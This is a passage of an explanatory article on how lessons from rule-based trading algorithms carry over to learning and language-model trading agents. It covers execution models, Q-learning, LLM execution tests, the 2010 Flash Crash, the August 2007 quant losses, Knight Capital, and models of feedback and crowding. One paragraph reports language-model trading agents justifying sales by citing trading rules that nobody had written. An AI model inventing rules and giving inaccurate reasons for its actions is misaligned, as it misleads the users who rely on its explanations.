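# How far lessons from rule-based trading algorithms apply to learning and language-model agents

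## Rule-based algorithms, learning agents and language-model agents

Automated trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell in financial markets. For decades most of these programs followed rules that people wrote, could read and could test before use, and investigators and economists learned a lot from cases where the rules misfired. Two newer kinds of program work differently. Learning agents form their strategy by trial and error. Language-model agents pass the decision to a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Some language-model agents already trade with real money. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the older programs as automating the execution of human decisions and the newer ones as automating the decisions themselves.

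Rule-based trading algorithms have a longer record than learning and language-model agents. Whether a lesson from one kind of automated trader applies to another depends on how each makes decisions, so it helps to compare how all three would sell a large block of shares.

### Why a large sale is difficult

Most electronic exchanges run a limit order book. A limit order offers to buy or sell up to a set number of shares at a stated price. *Double Deep Q-Learning for Optimal Execution* (2018) explains that any unmatched part stays in the book until another trader accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best prices in the book. A market is liquid when traders can buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much, and many shares waiting near the current price are a rough sign of this.

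Hendricks and Wilcox (2014) give an example of a buyer's order in *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss framework for optimal trade execution*. Sellers are offering 3,000 shares at 100.00, 4,000 at 100.50, 5,000 at 102.30, 6,000 at 103.00 and 2,000 at 105.50. A market order for 10,000 shares buys all the shares at the two lowest prices and some at the third, at an average price of 100.89. An order for 20,000 would buy all the shares on offer, at an average of about 102.13. This effect, in which a trader's own orders worsen the price, is called price impact, and it works in reverse for a seller. Part of the impact is temporary, because new offers refill the book, but part may be permanent, because other traders notice the buying and raise their prices.

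Large traders therefore split their orders. In the example, the buyer takes the second 10,000 shares one period later, after the order book has refilled, and pays 100.12. The market may move the wrong way while the trader waits, so programs that execute large orders have to balance that risk against price impact.

### One sale, three traders

Suppose a fund wants to sell 6,000 shares between 10:30 and 11:00 and allows one decision a minute. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an order of this size and length as an example.

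**A rule-based algorithm** is a trading program whose decisions follow instructions written by people and do not change unless people change them. The simplest instruction for this sale is to divide the quantity by the number of decisions, which gives 200 shares a minute. Practitioners call this TWAP, for time-weighted average price. A more refined rule comes from a model by Almgren and Chriss that banks and brokers often take as their starting point. It fixes how many shares should remain unsold at each time t:

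remaining(t) = X × sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT)

Here X is the total to sell, T is the time allowed, sinh is the hyperbolic sine function and κ sets the urgency. When trades are close together, κ² is roughly λσ²/η, where λ measures the seller's dislike of risk, σ the volatility of the price and η the strength of temporary price impact. A risk-averse seller in a volatile stock has a large κ and sells early. As κ approaches zero, the schedule approaches TWAP. With κT = 2, the fund would sell about 3,100 shares in the first ten minutes, 1,700 in the next ten and 1,200 in the last.

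People choose λ, estimate σ and η, and can write down every order before the first one goes out. Other rules, such as buying when the price rises above its recent average, respond to the market. Nobody can list their orders in advance, but anyone with the code can work out what the program will do for any given input. The drawback is that these rules are rigid. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading systems that use language models, notes that simple, fast systems may keep applying outdated patterns after the structure of the market has shifted.

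**A learning agent** forms its strategy by trial and error, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for its actions and comes to favour those that earned more. Hendricks and Wilcox's agent starts from the Almgren-Chriss schedule and learns when to depart from it. In each period it observes the time elapsed, the number of shares remaining, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and the number of shares on offer. It then trades between zero and double the scheduled amount, in steps of a quarter of that amount. If the schedule calls for 200 shares, the agent may sell none, 50, 100 and so on up to 400. It trades any shares left at the end with a market order.

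The method is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(x, a), for every state x it can observe and every action a it can take. The entry estimates the total reward to expect from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each trial the agent corrects one entry:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a))

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value. The reward r is the cost of the latest trade with a minus sign. The next state is x′, and max Q(x′, b) is the highest entry for that state over all available actions b. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Hendricks and Wilcox use 1, so a saving at the end of the sale is worth as much as one at the start. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much a single trial changes the estimate, and it falls during training. In the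 final period there is no next state, so the term with γ drops out.

In a made-up example, the table holds −10 for selling 200 shares in the current state, which means an expected cost of 10 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the rest of the sale. The agent sells the 200 shares at a cost of 4 basis points and reaches a state whose best entry is −3, so this trial gives a new estimate of −7. With α = 0.2, the entry moves a fifth of the way toward −7, to −9.4.

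An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would never find out whether another was better, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results are unknown. Agents commonly take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one occasionally. The table is guaranteed to converge on the right values only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Real training falls short of that, so the entries for rare market conditions, such as a crash, are based on few trials or none.

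The consequences of an agent's exploration depend heavily on where it happens. Hendricks and Wilcox train their agent on recorded order books, going through the same six months of data once for each combination of period, remaining quantity and action. Mistakes there lose no money, but the method assumes that the agent's trades leave the market unchanged. Training in a simulated market can avoid that assumption. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a simulator essential because training takes thousands of runs, and Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, train their agent in an artificial order book whose order flow responds to trades. In a live market, every experiment is a real order that can lose money and that other traders' programs may react to.

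Hendricks and Wilcox trained an agent on South African share data from the first half of 2012 and tested it on the second half. It lowered the median cost of trading by 4.8% on average compared with the plain Almgren-Chriss schedule, but its costs varied more from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.22% against 0.14%. The Almgren-Chriss rule includes a term for risk, whereas the agent's reward counted only cost, so the agent learned to reduce cost without regard to risk. This would not have been obvious from the agent's table of learned values, which in the finest-grained version works out to 108,000 entries, each a number without a reason attached. Later systems replace the table with a neural network, which has no entries to look up.

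**A language-model agent** is a large language model connected to data and tools so that it can decide on and place trades. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) documents the whole path from instruction to order in DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded their users' cryptocurrency. Each user set five sliders, for matters such as risk and trade size, and could add a strategy in ordinary language. Software combined these with a standard template, current market prices, the agent's holdings, its recent actions, notes from earlier rounds and the time. The result was the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model then produced its reasoning and exactly one tool call, a structured request that another program can carry out, to buy, sell or observe. A separate layer of ordinary code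 checked the request against the available balance, the permitted tokens and the size limits, and submitted it for settlement only if it passed. On a stock exchange, the order would state the side, the quantity, the limit price and how long it stays valid.

For the sale of 6,000 shares, Shen and colleagues give the model the order, the last half-hour of prices and volumes, and the TWAP schedule. The model divides the half-hour into six slots and gives each a score aₙ between −1 and 1, along with a confidence c between 0 and 1 in the whole plan. A fixed formula turns the scores into the share of the order that slot n receives:

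wₙ = (1 − λc) × 1/N + λc × exp(aₙ) / Σ exp(aⱼ)

N is the number of slots, the sum runs over all slots, and λ, which is unrelated to the risk term above, limits the model's influence. Shen and colleagues set λ to 0.3, so even a maximum sell signal with full confidence can raise one slot's allocation only from 1,000 shares to about 1,770. Every minute, a second call to the model adjusts the amount due by up to half, so 200 shares can become anything from 100 to 300.

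In tests on Shenzhen stock data from April 2026, the better of two models beat TWAP by 1.02 basis points. The other's gain was about half as large and of borderline statistical significance. Shen and colleagues ran every order eight times, because the same prompt can produce different answers, and removed stock names and dates, because the models' training text may have covered the period. The main test filled each order in full at the best quoted price, whatever its size, so it left out price impact, which is the reason for splitting orders. The agent still beat TWAP when a stricter version capped each trade at the quantity available at that price, but the recorded prices still could not react to its selling. The survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) finds the same limitation in most work on order execution by language models.

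A language-model agent's strategy comes from the user's words, the developer's template and whatever the model absorbed in training. Lopez-Lira, in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, found that agents in a simulated stock market kept to their assigned strategy even when it lost money. But the effect of an instruction is hard to predict from its wording. When Barton and colleagues moved one sentence about fees, unchanged, from the eighth paragraph of a prompt to the first, the share of the model's written explanations that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. In early tests, 57% of the model's explanations for selling cited trading rules that nobody had written, and changes to the prompt cut that to 3%.

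### Where the three differ

| | Rule-based algorithm | Learning agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the strategy | People write it | People choose the reward, the inputs and the permitted actions; training produces the strategy | Users and developers write the prompt; the model's training supplies the rest |
| Does it change after deployment? | Only when people edit it | Not if its owner freezes it after training; otherwise as it goes on learning | Yes, through a new prompt, stored notes or an update by the model's provider |
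| Can people read it? | Yes | A small table, though without reasons; a neural network, hardly | The prompt and the stated reasons, but not the process that links them |
| How do people test it? | Inspection of the code and replay of past data | Training on earlier data or in a simulator, then trials on later data | Replay with identifying details removed, repeated several times |
| How fast does it act? | Down to nanoseconds | Microseconds to milliseconds for a small network | About a second to several minutes |
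| What makes two of them alike? | The same rule or the same trigger | The same training data, reward or learning method | The same underlying model, prompt template or data |

Language models are much slower than the fastest trading hardware. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that collects the figures, reports that this hardware sends an order 13.9 nanoseconds after the last piece of market data it needs, while a mid-sized language model took 0.71 to 1.30 seconds per decision in a simulated trading test, at least fifty million times as long. Systems that consult several models are slower still. In *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026), the morning round of analysis and trading takes a median of ten minutes. Language models can still play a part in fast markets, because a slow model can choose the strategy and leave the orders to a fast rule-based program. The two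 systems for splitting orders described above already mix kinds of algorithm, since each places a learned or generated adjustment on top of a fixed schedule. A lesson may therefore apply to one layer of a system and fail for another.

Similarity matters because traders who act alike buy or sell at the same time. Two firms using the same rule can find that out by comparing code, but firms whose agents run on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many firms build applications, may get similar decisions from quite different prompts. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) counted 1,544 of 3,454 active agents in DX Terminal Pro buying the same token within one hour. The agents all ran on one model, but they also shared a template and a market, so the count does not show how much of the similarity came from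 the model.

### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from past failures consists of a mechanism and the conditions it needs, and it applies to a new kind of trader where those conditions still hold. Aldridge gives a good test case, a 1993 experiment in which Gode and Sunder let computer traders bid at random, barring them only from trading at a loss. The market was nearly as efficient as one with human traders, and economists concluded that good market rules can make up for naive participants. Aldridge points out that this argument assumes the traders' errors are independent. Agents that share a model or training data may make the same error together, and the result would then not apply to them.

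Warnings can be tested in the same way. In a cascade, a price move triggers trades that push the price further in the same direction. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, high-frequency programs amplified a fall that they had not started. A downward cascade needs enough traders who sell when the price falls and too little liquidity to absorb their sales. Both conditions can hold whether a person wrote the strategy or an agent learned it. Assessing this risk for a learning agent therefore requires finding out whether training has taught it to sell when prices fall, and how many others have learned the same.

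Testing before deployment protects a market only if the program in use is the one that passed the test. A fixed rule meets this condition until somebody edits it, but an agent that keeps learning does not, and a language-model agent can stop meeting it without any action by the firm, when the provider updates the model. The system in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* proposes changes to its own workings at the end of each quarter. The record of rule-based trading provides little evidence either way about exploration. A rule-based program may send a small order to probe for hidden buyers or sellers, but people have decided in advance how it will respond, and it does not revise its strategy from the results. Evidence on exploration has to come from theory, simulated markets, experiments and the agents that already trade.

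## What investigations of real market failures found about rule-based algorithms

Rule-based trading is best documented where it failed, because a large failure gives regulators a reason to collect records that firms otherwise keep private. This section draws mainly on three episodes: the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the losses of quantitative funds in August 2007 and the breakdown at the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Investigators could trace trading by individual accounts in the Flash Crash and the history of changes to Knight's software. For August 2007, researchers had little more than public prices and press reports, so the lessons from that month rest on weaker evidence.

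### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US futures and share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, on 30 September 2010. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's central passages and use the exchange's records to examine how fast traders behaved.

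The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Its value rises and falls with the index, so an investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as protection against a general fall. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with prices already volatile and liquidity thinning, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares in this way. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

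Tying sales to trading volume is sensible because heavy trading usually means that many buyers are present, so the market should easily absorb a fixed share of it. But volume also rises when the same traders buy and resell the same contracts. A 9% rule sells about 900 contracts in the minute after 10,000 change hands and 2,700 in the minute after 30,000 do, even if no new buyers have arrived who want to keep them.

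By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 9% of volume, that implies roughly 390,000 contracts traded in 13 minutes, or 30,000 a minute. Based on Kirilenko and colleagues' figures, the average over the previous three days was about 5,900 a minute. At that pace, the same rule would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken well over two hours to complete the order. The rule stayed the same, but the market's reaction made the program sell about five times as fast.

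### Where the buyers went

The staffs found that the program first sold to fast traders and other intermediaries, investors who wanted the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold shares or a fund that tracks the index, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied how the fast traders behaved, using data on more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. They classed an account as an intermediary if, on the three days before the crash, it traded regularly but held only small positions during and at the end of each day. They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. Because they used only the earlier days to classify accounts, an account's conduct in the crash could not affect its label.

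On 6 May, when trading volume more than doubled, the High Frequency Traders accounted for about 29% of it, or well over a million contracts. Yet their combined net position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, because they sold them on almost as fast as they bought them. Euromoney's *Securities trading*, summarising the staffs' explanation, describes fast traders buying and selling in a circle for lack of other buyers, a pattern nicknamed "hot potato". This trading counted towards the volume that set the pace of the selling program.

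The Market Makers never held more than 1,500 contracts net. In the 13 minutes of the fall, investors who were selling to reduce their holdings sold about 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. Intermediaries willing to hold fewer than 6,000 contracts between them could not fill that gap. Arbitrageurs and other traders who could take larger positions absorbed most of it, but only at much lower prices. By 2:45:28 the book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the quantity at the start of the day.

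The fast traders' programs do not appear to have malfunctioned. For every second, Kirilenko and colleagues compared the change in the High Frequency Traders' holdings with price changes in that second and the 20 before it. On normal days these accounts tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, over periods of a few seconds. The researchers detected no change in this pattern during the crash, but they did detect one in the Market Makers' trading. The regressions could have missed a change, and they cannot show who moved the price, because prices and holdings influence each other. The results are still consistent with programs that traded on 6 May as they did every day, in a market that could no longer absorb their trades. Shortly before 2:45:28 the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier in the decline, while the price dropped sharply.

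In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the High Frequency Traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of slower participants. In their data on ordinary trading from 3 to 5 May, the High Frequency Traders made 34% of all purchases that took up an existing offer, but 58% of those among the last 100 contracts sold before the price rose. They removed the last offers at the old price and left slower traders to pay the new one. When prices are falling, the same behaviour removes the last buy orders just as others need them.

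### What the pause did

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop orders are standing instructions to buy or sell once the price reaches a certain level, and in a falling market one stop order can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The safeguard checks whether such a chain would move the E-mini more than six index points, and if so it halts trading before the chain can run. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

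Trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level. The pause interrupted the feedback in several ways. Without trades, falling prices could not trigger more stop orders, and the selling program had no new volume to follow. Buyers also had time to put orders back in the book. We cannot tell from one event which of these effects mattered, or whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

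The halt also covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling after the futures began to recover, partly because there were very few buyers for retail customers' stop orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

Not everyone accepted the staffs' account. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the selling program never sent orders that would execute immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its sell orders were market orders, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. Menkveld and Yueshen also argued that the link between the E-mini and the main fund tracking the same index may have broken down that afternoon. The dispute is about how much of the fall the program caused, not about its pacing rule or the shortage of buyers.

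Investigators could be this certain because they had two kinds of evidence. People had chosen the selling program's rule, which can be stated in one sentence. The exchange's records gave the buyer, seller, price, quantity and time to the second of each trade, and marked which side had started it. The paper reports nothing about the fast traders' own code. It infers their behaviour from their trades, and it leaves open whether they were reacting to changes in other traders' orders or to private information, because the data omit orders that never executed. The same method would work equally well on agents whose strategies nobody wrote, but it would also leave their reasons for trading unclear.

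### August 2007: one fund's sale, other funds' losses

Speed played a much smaller part in the losses of August 2007. The funds involved were mostly market-neutral, meaning they bought shares they expected to do well and sold borrowed shares they expected to do badly, in similar amounts, so that general market movements largely cancelled out. They chose shares by statistical measures, such as a low price relative to a company's book value (its assets minus its debts) or recent growth in earnings. The profit on each share was small, so the funds borrowed to hold large positions.

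From Monday 6 August to Thursday 9 August, some of the most successful of these funds reported record losses. According to press reports collected in Khandani and Lo (2008), *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, Tykhe Capital's largest fund was down about 20%, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", as quoted in Khandani and Lo's first paper on the episode. If price changes followed the bell curve that simple risk models assume, nobody would expect even one such move in the lifetime of the universe, so the models probably left something out.

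Khandani and Lo propose that losses spread between funds with similar portfolios. Under their "unwind hypothesis", at least one large market-neutral fund had to close positions quickly, probably to raise cash or reduce borrowing after losses in an unrelated market. Selling the shares it owned pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had sold short pushed those prices up. Any fund with a similar portfolio then lost money on both sides. Some had to cut their own positions, which moved the same prices further.

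In a made-up example, a fund has $100 million of its own money, owns $400 million of shares and has sold short another $400 million, so its positions are eight times its capital. The shares it owns fall by 1% and those it sold short rise by 1%. It loses $8 million, which leaves $92 million of capital. If its lender or its own policy limits positions to eight times capital, the limit is now $736 million. The fund holds $800 million, so it must cut $64 million by selling shares it owns and buying back shares it sold short. Those trades can push prices further in the same direction and cause more losses. How far this continues depends on the size of each response, which is the subject of the models of feedback and crowding.

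Khandani and Lo could not see any fund's positions, so they simulated long and short portfolios based on five well-known measures, three of value and two of momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning). The value portfolios declined steadily through July while the momentum portfolios rose, which suggests that somebody was already selling a value portfolio. Five-minute prices drawn from about 805 million trades then pointed to two bursts of selling, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. Both began in the shares of financial companies.

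Khandani and Lo also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which buys shares that have just fallen and sells those that have just risen, expecting prices to bounce back. It made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost heavily during it. Traders who could hold their positions longer did better. Khandani and Lo infer that market makers withdrew capital from 8 August, when forced sellers needed them most, and they keep this explanation in the 2011 journal version. On 10 August the funds' strategies rebounded strongly. A rebound fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies, because a price that falls on bad news would not be expected to recover when the selling stops.

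All of this is inferred from prices. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses speculative and ask readers to be sceptical. In their first paper they supposed that some insiders knew what had happened. A year later they thought that even firms directly involved might not have understood the wider market they were trading in.

The mechanism required overlapping portfolios, borrowed money or loss limits that forced sales, and too few traders willing to take the other side. The funds did not have to share code or communicate. Either a program or a risk manager could order a sale, as long as a policy required it. Each fund could read its own programs, but the danger came from other funds' holdings, which it could not see. A study by Goldman's asset management arm, published that month, found no obvious early warning signs.

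### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The Knight case concerns one piece of software at one firm. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares, for itself and its customers. One of its systems, SMARS, took large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the whole quantity had traded. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives an unusually specific, step-by-step account of the failure, though Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

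SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never removed. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting whether Power Peg would still stop sending child orders.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new retail order programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. Its developers wrote new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once turned Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code to the eight SMARS servers in stages but missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

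On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg. Because the counter was gone, that server kept sending child orders for each parent order regardless of how many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but it had no link to signal SMARS to stop.

The error turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, totaling over 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors traded at distorted prices.

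Knight had several chances to keep the mistake small. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. The main risk-monitoring screen relied on people to notice a problem, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had a cap on order prices, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 orders had.

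The SEC also found that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check would have detected millions of orders going out for 212 coming in, even if nobody knew about Power Peg. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

Because the code was readable, investigators could trace Knight's loss back through a missed server and a reused flag to an edit made seven years earlier. Knight's engineers had the same code, but the SEC order describes them trying to identify the fault while the firm stayed connected to the market and kept sending orders. An explanation that takes months to assemble is useful for assigning responsibility and guiding repairs, but stopping the loss within the hour required a limit that took effect before anyone understood the fault.

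### Were the old algorithms fixed, written by hand and tested?

The three cases only partly support the simple picture of older trading programs as fixed, written by hand and tested before use.

Knight's router had a written, readable rule at every moment, but the rule changed over time. An edit in 2005 removed a safeguard from an unused function, and the damage stayed hidden until a deployment in 2012 reactivated the function. For several days the firm also ran two versions of the program on different servers. People can change a rule-based algorithm without knowing what they have changed, so drift, in the loose sense of behaviour moving away from what the owner believes it to be, predates learning agents.

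Testing also gave less protection than one might expect. Knight did not retest the old function after changing the code, and had no procedure for checking that its servers were running the intended software. Even a thorough test of the new code alone would have missed the problem, because the new code worked. In the Flash Crash, a test of the selling program on recorded prices would have shown it following volume as intended, but could not have shown how the market would respond to it. The same weakness affects learning agents trained on recorded data.

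The claim that people wrote the rules by hand is hardest to check for the quantitative funds. Their strategies used statistical models, in which people choose the form and estimate the numbers from data. When a firm re-estimates those numbers on fresh data, its trading changes although nobody has rewritten a rule. The funds' risk models also depended on past data. Khandani and Lo cite August 2007 reports by the analyst Rothman, who concluded that these models understated the danger because their calibration did not account for quantitative managers creating their "own contagion". In other words, the models were fitted to a period when fewer funds traded this way.

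Renaissance Technologies, one of whose funds was down 8.7% by the second week of August 2007, had hired Peter Brown and Robert Mercer from IBM in 1993. At IBM they had worked on speech recognition and translation by training statistical models on large amounts of data. Funds do not disclose their strategies, so outsiders cannot tell how much Renaissance's trading programs learned for themselves, or what proportion of the 2007 portfolios came from hand-written rules, fitted models or machine learning. The evidence of crowding from that month may therefore include programs that learned, and it should not be treated as a record of rule-based algorithms alone.

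Rule-based and learning algorithms therefore differ less than they first appear to in how they change after deployment, and even less in how they are tested. They still differ greatly in exploration, which none of the three investigations describes, and in how easily people can find the cause of a failure. Re-estimating a model changes a few numbers whose meaning people know, and a bad deployment leaves a dated file. A neural network trained by trial and error has no short rule to inspect, like the 9% volume target of 2010, and no obvious place to look for the fault.

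### Lessons and their conditions

1. Selling can accelerate itself when a trader's pace depends on something that the selling increases, such as volume, and no limit on price or time holds it back. The Flash Crash program had this defect by design, but a trader could also learn such a response.

2. Fast intermediaries supply liquidity only up to small positions. This matters when an order is large compared with what they will hold and they have no duty to go on buying.

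3. A short halt can stop a cascade if willing buyers exist and need only time to return, and if the halt reaches every market to which the selling has spread. The support comes from one five-second pause with nothing to compare it with.

4. Similar portfolios transmit losses between firms that have no dealings with each other. The conditions are overlapping positions, borrowing or loss limits that force sales, and market makers who withdraw. The evidence is indirect, though the mechanism does not depend on who or what chose the portfolios.

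5. Testing stops protecting a market wherever the program in use can come to differ from the tested one without anybody checking, whether through an edit, a missed server or new estimates.

6. An error at machine speed outruns human diagnosis unless an automatic limit can block orders. The limit has to work without knowing the cause, and it has to connect to the system that sends the orders.

7. Investigators can explain a failure when they have both readable instructions and records of who traded. With trading records alone they can describe what a program did, and with public prices alone they can only suggest what probably happened.

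## What models of feedback and crowding say about any automated trader

Nobody can rerun the Flash Crash or the losses of August 2007 with one condition changed, but two short formulas allow that kind of comparison. One describes selling that feeds on itself, and the other describes traders who act alike. Both leave out most of what happens in a real market, which makes it easier to see what traders must be like for the danger to arise.

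### Selling that feeds on itself

Suppose that traders together sell S million dollars of shares for every 1% that the price falls, and that each million dollars of sales lowers the price by L per cent. Bad news takes 1% off the price. Traders respond by selling S million dollars, and those sales lower the price by a further S × L per cent. This product is the gain, g. The second fall triggers sales that cause a third fall of g² per cent, and so on. The total fall, in per cent, is

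1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

provided that g is below 1.

If S is $40 million and L is 0.015% per $1 million, g is 0.6. The 1% shock becomes a fall of 2.5%, and traders sell $100 million along the way. If S is $60 million, g is 0.9, the fall is 10% and sales reach $600 million. These figures are illustrative, but the formula makes the fall grow faster than S. Here, raising S by half made the fall four times as deep. At an S of about $67 million, g reaches 1 and the rounds of selling stop shrinking. The price then keeps falling until something outside the formula stops it, such as new buyers or a trading halt.

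L matters as much as S, and it can change within minutes, as it did when the E-mini order book emptied in the Flash Crash. If L doubles to 0.03%, the gain for a group of traders with an S of $40 million rises from 0.6 to 1.2, even though none of them has changed strategy.

Anyone can calculate S for a written rule. Portfolio insurance, a strategy from the 1980s, sells shares as prices fall, to keep a portfolio above a chosen floor. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, reports that investors ran $60–90 billion of shares under such formulas in October 1987, and derives how the formulas respond to price changes. The investor holds m dollars of shares for every dollar of wealth above the floor. With $100 of wealth, a floor of $80 and m = 3, that means $60 of shares. After a 1% fall, the shares are worth $59.40 and total wealth is $99.40. The rule now allows only 3 × $19.40, or $58.20,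 of shares, so the investor sells $1.20. If $10 billion of wealth followed this rule, S would be $120 million.

The formula's weakest assumption is that every million dollars of sales has the same effect on the price. Kohli's main model instead uses a square-root law, under which four times as much selling moves the price about twice as far. Each extra sale moves the price less than the one before, so the gain falls as selling builds up and cascades tend to stop on their own. But price impact in the model also rises with volatility, which raises the gain in turbulent markets. A low gain in a quiet month is therefore poor evidence about the gain in a crash.

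### Similar orders from many traders

The second formula concerns how orders add up. Let N traders each place an order that may be a purchase or a sale, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. Let r be the correlation between any two orders, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always match. The variance of the total order is the sum of N variances, each s², and N(N − 1) covariances, each r × s²:

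variance of the total = N s² (1 + (N − 1) r)

Suppose each of 100 traders places an order with standard deviation s. If the orders are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the total is 10s, because most purchases and sales cancel out. If the correlation between any two traders' orders is 0.2, it is about 46s. The gap widens as the number of traders grows. For 10,000 traders the figures are 100s and about 4,470s, so even a modest correlation between pairs of traders can account for most of the variation in the group's total.

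*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result for the average order rather than the total. The variance of the average order is (1 − r)s²/N + r s². Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second, which the researchers call a floor, unchanged. With r = 0.2, the average order of a very large crowd varies about as much as that of five independent traders, because the equivalent number of independent traders approaches 1/r.

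Automated traders can make correlated trades without sharing a strategy. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) describes a typing error in an earnings report by the ride-hailing company Lyft, which gave a forecast improvement in profitability as 500 basis points instead of 50. Trading algorithms rushed to buy, and the shares rose 60% in after-hours trading before people noticed the mistake. The algorithms may have had little in common except that they read the same report.

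In the two formulas, correlation determines the size of the first wave of orders, and the gain determines how much further selling that wave triggers. Either can cause problems without the other. For example, traders with a high r who never react to prices can still cause a large one-off move.

### What depends on the kind of agent

Neither formula contains a term for how a trader came to respond as it does. The arithmetic is the same whether S comes from a line of code, from training or from a language model's reading of a prompt. This suggests that the lessons about feedback and crowding carry over from rule-based algorithms to learning and language-model agents, but it doesn't establish whether real agents have a large S or a high r. The kind of agent affects how large these numbers are, how people can measure them and how long a measurement stays valid.

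A developer can calculate S for portfolio insurance from its rule. The owner of a learning agent has to estimate S by giving the agent falling prices and recording how much it sells. These estimates are least reliable for steep falls, which training rarely covers. For a language-model agent, the test must also cover many wordings of the prompt. If the model's provider updates it, S could change for all the provider's clients on the same day, so drift itself could make their trading correlated.

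How stable r is may depend on its source. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) contrasts firms that rely on the same AI signals with firms that resemble each other because of their borrowing and positions. Firms that share signals should make similar errors in both calm and turbulent markets. Firms with similar borrowing and positions should diverge under stress, because they cut their positions at different speeds. The paper proposes testing this by comparing how widely the returns of AI-using firms spread in turbulent and calm periods. If shared signals are the main source of r, supervisors could measure it before a crisis. But the test relies on quarterly holdings, so it could not detect agents that sell together for ten minutes.

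### A simulation of agent-managed wealth

Kohli's simulation applies both formulas to AI agents that manage household investments. The agents trade 20 large US shares in daily steps, with underlying returns drawn from real prices between 1990 and 2022. Each agent's opinion of a share has one part common to all foundation models, one specific to its own model and one that reflects its client. The agent updates its target portfolio when the client starts a conversation, which happens more often after large market moves. A separate risk check runs every day. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when estimated volatility exceeds a target, and 30% halve them once the client has lost 15% from the peak.

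Kohli derives the correlation between two agents' opinions as

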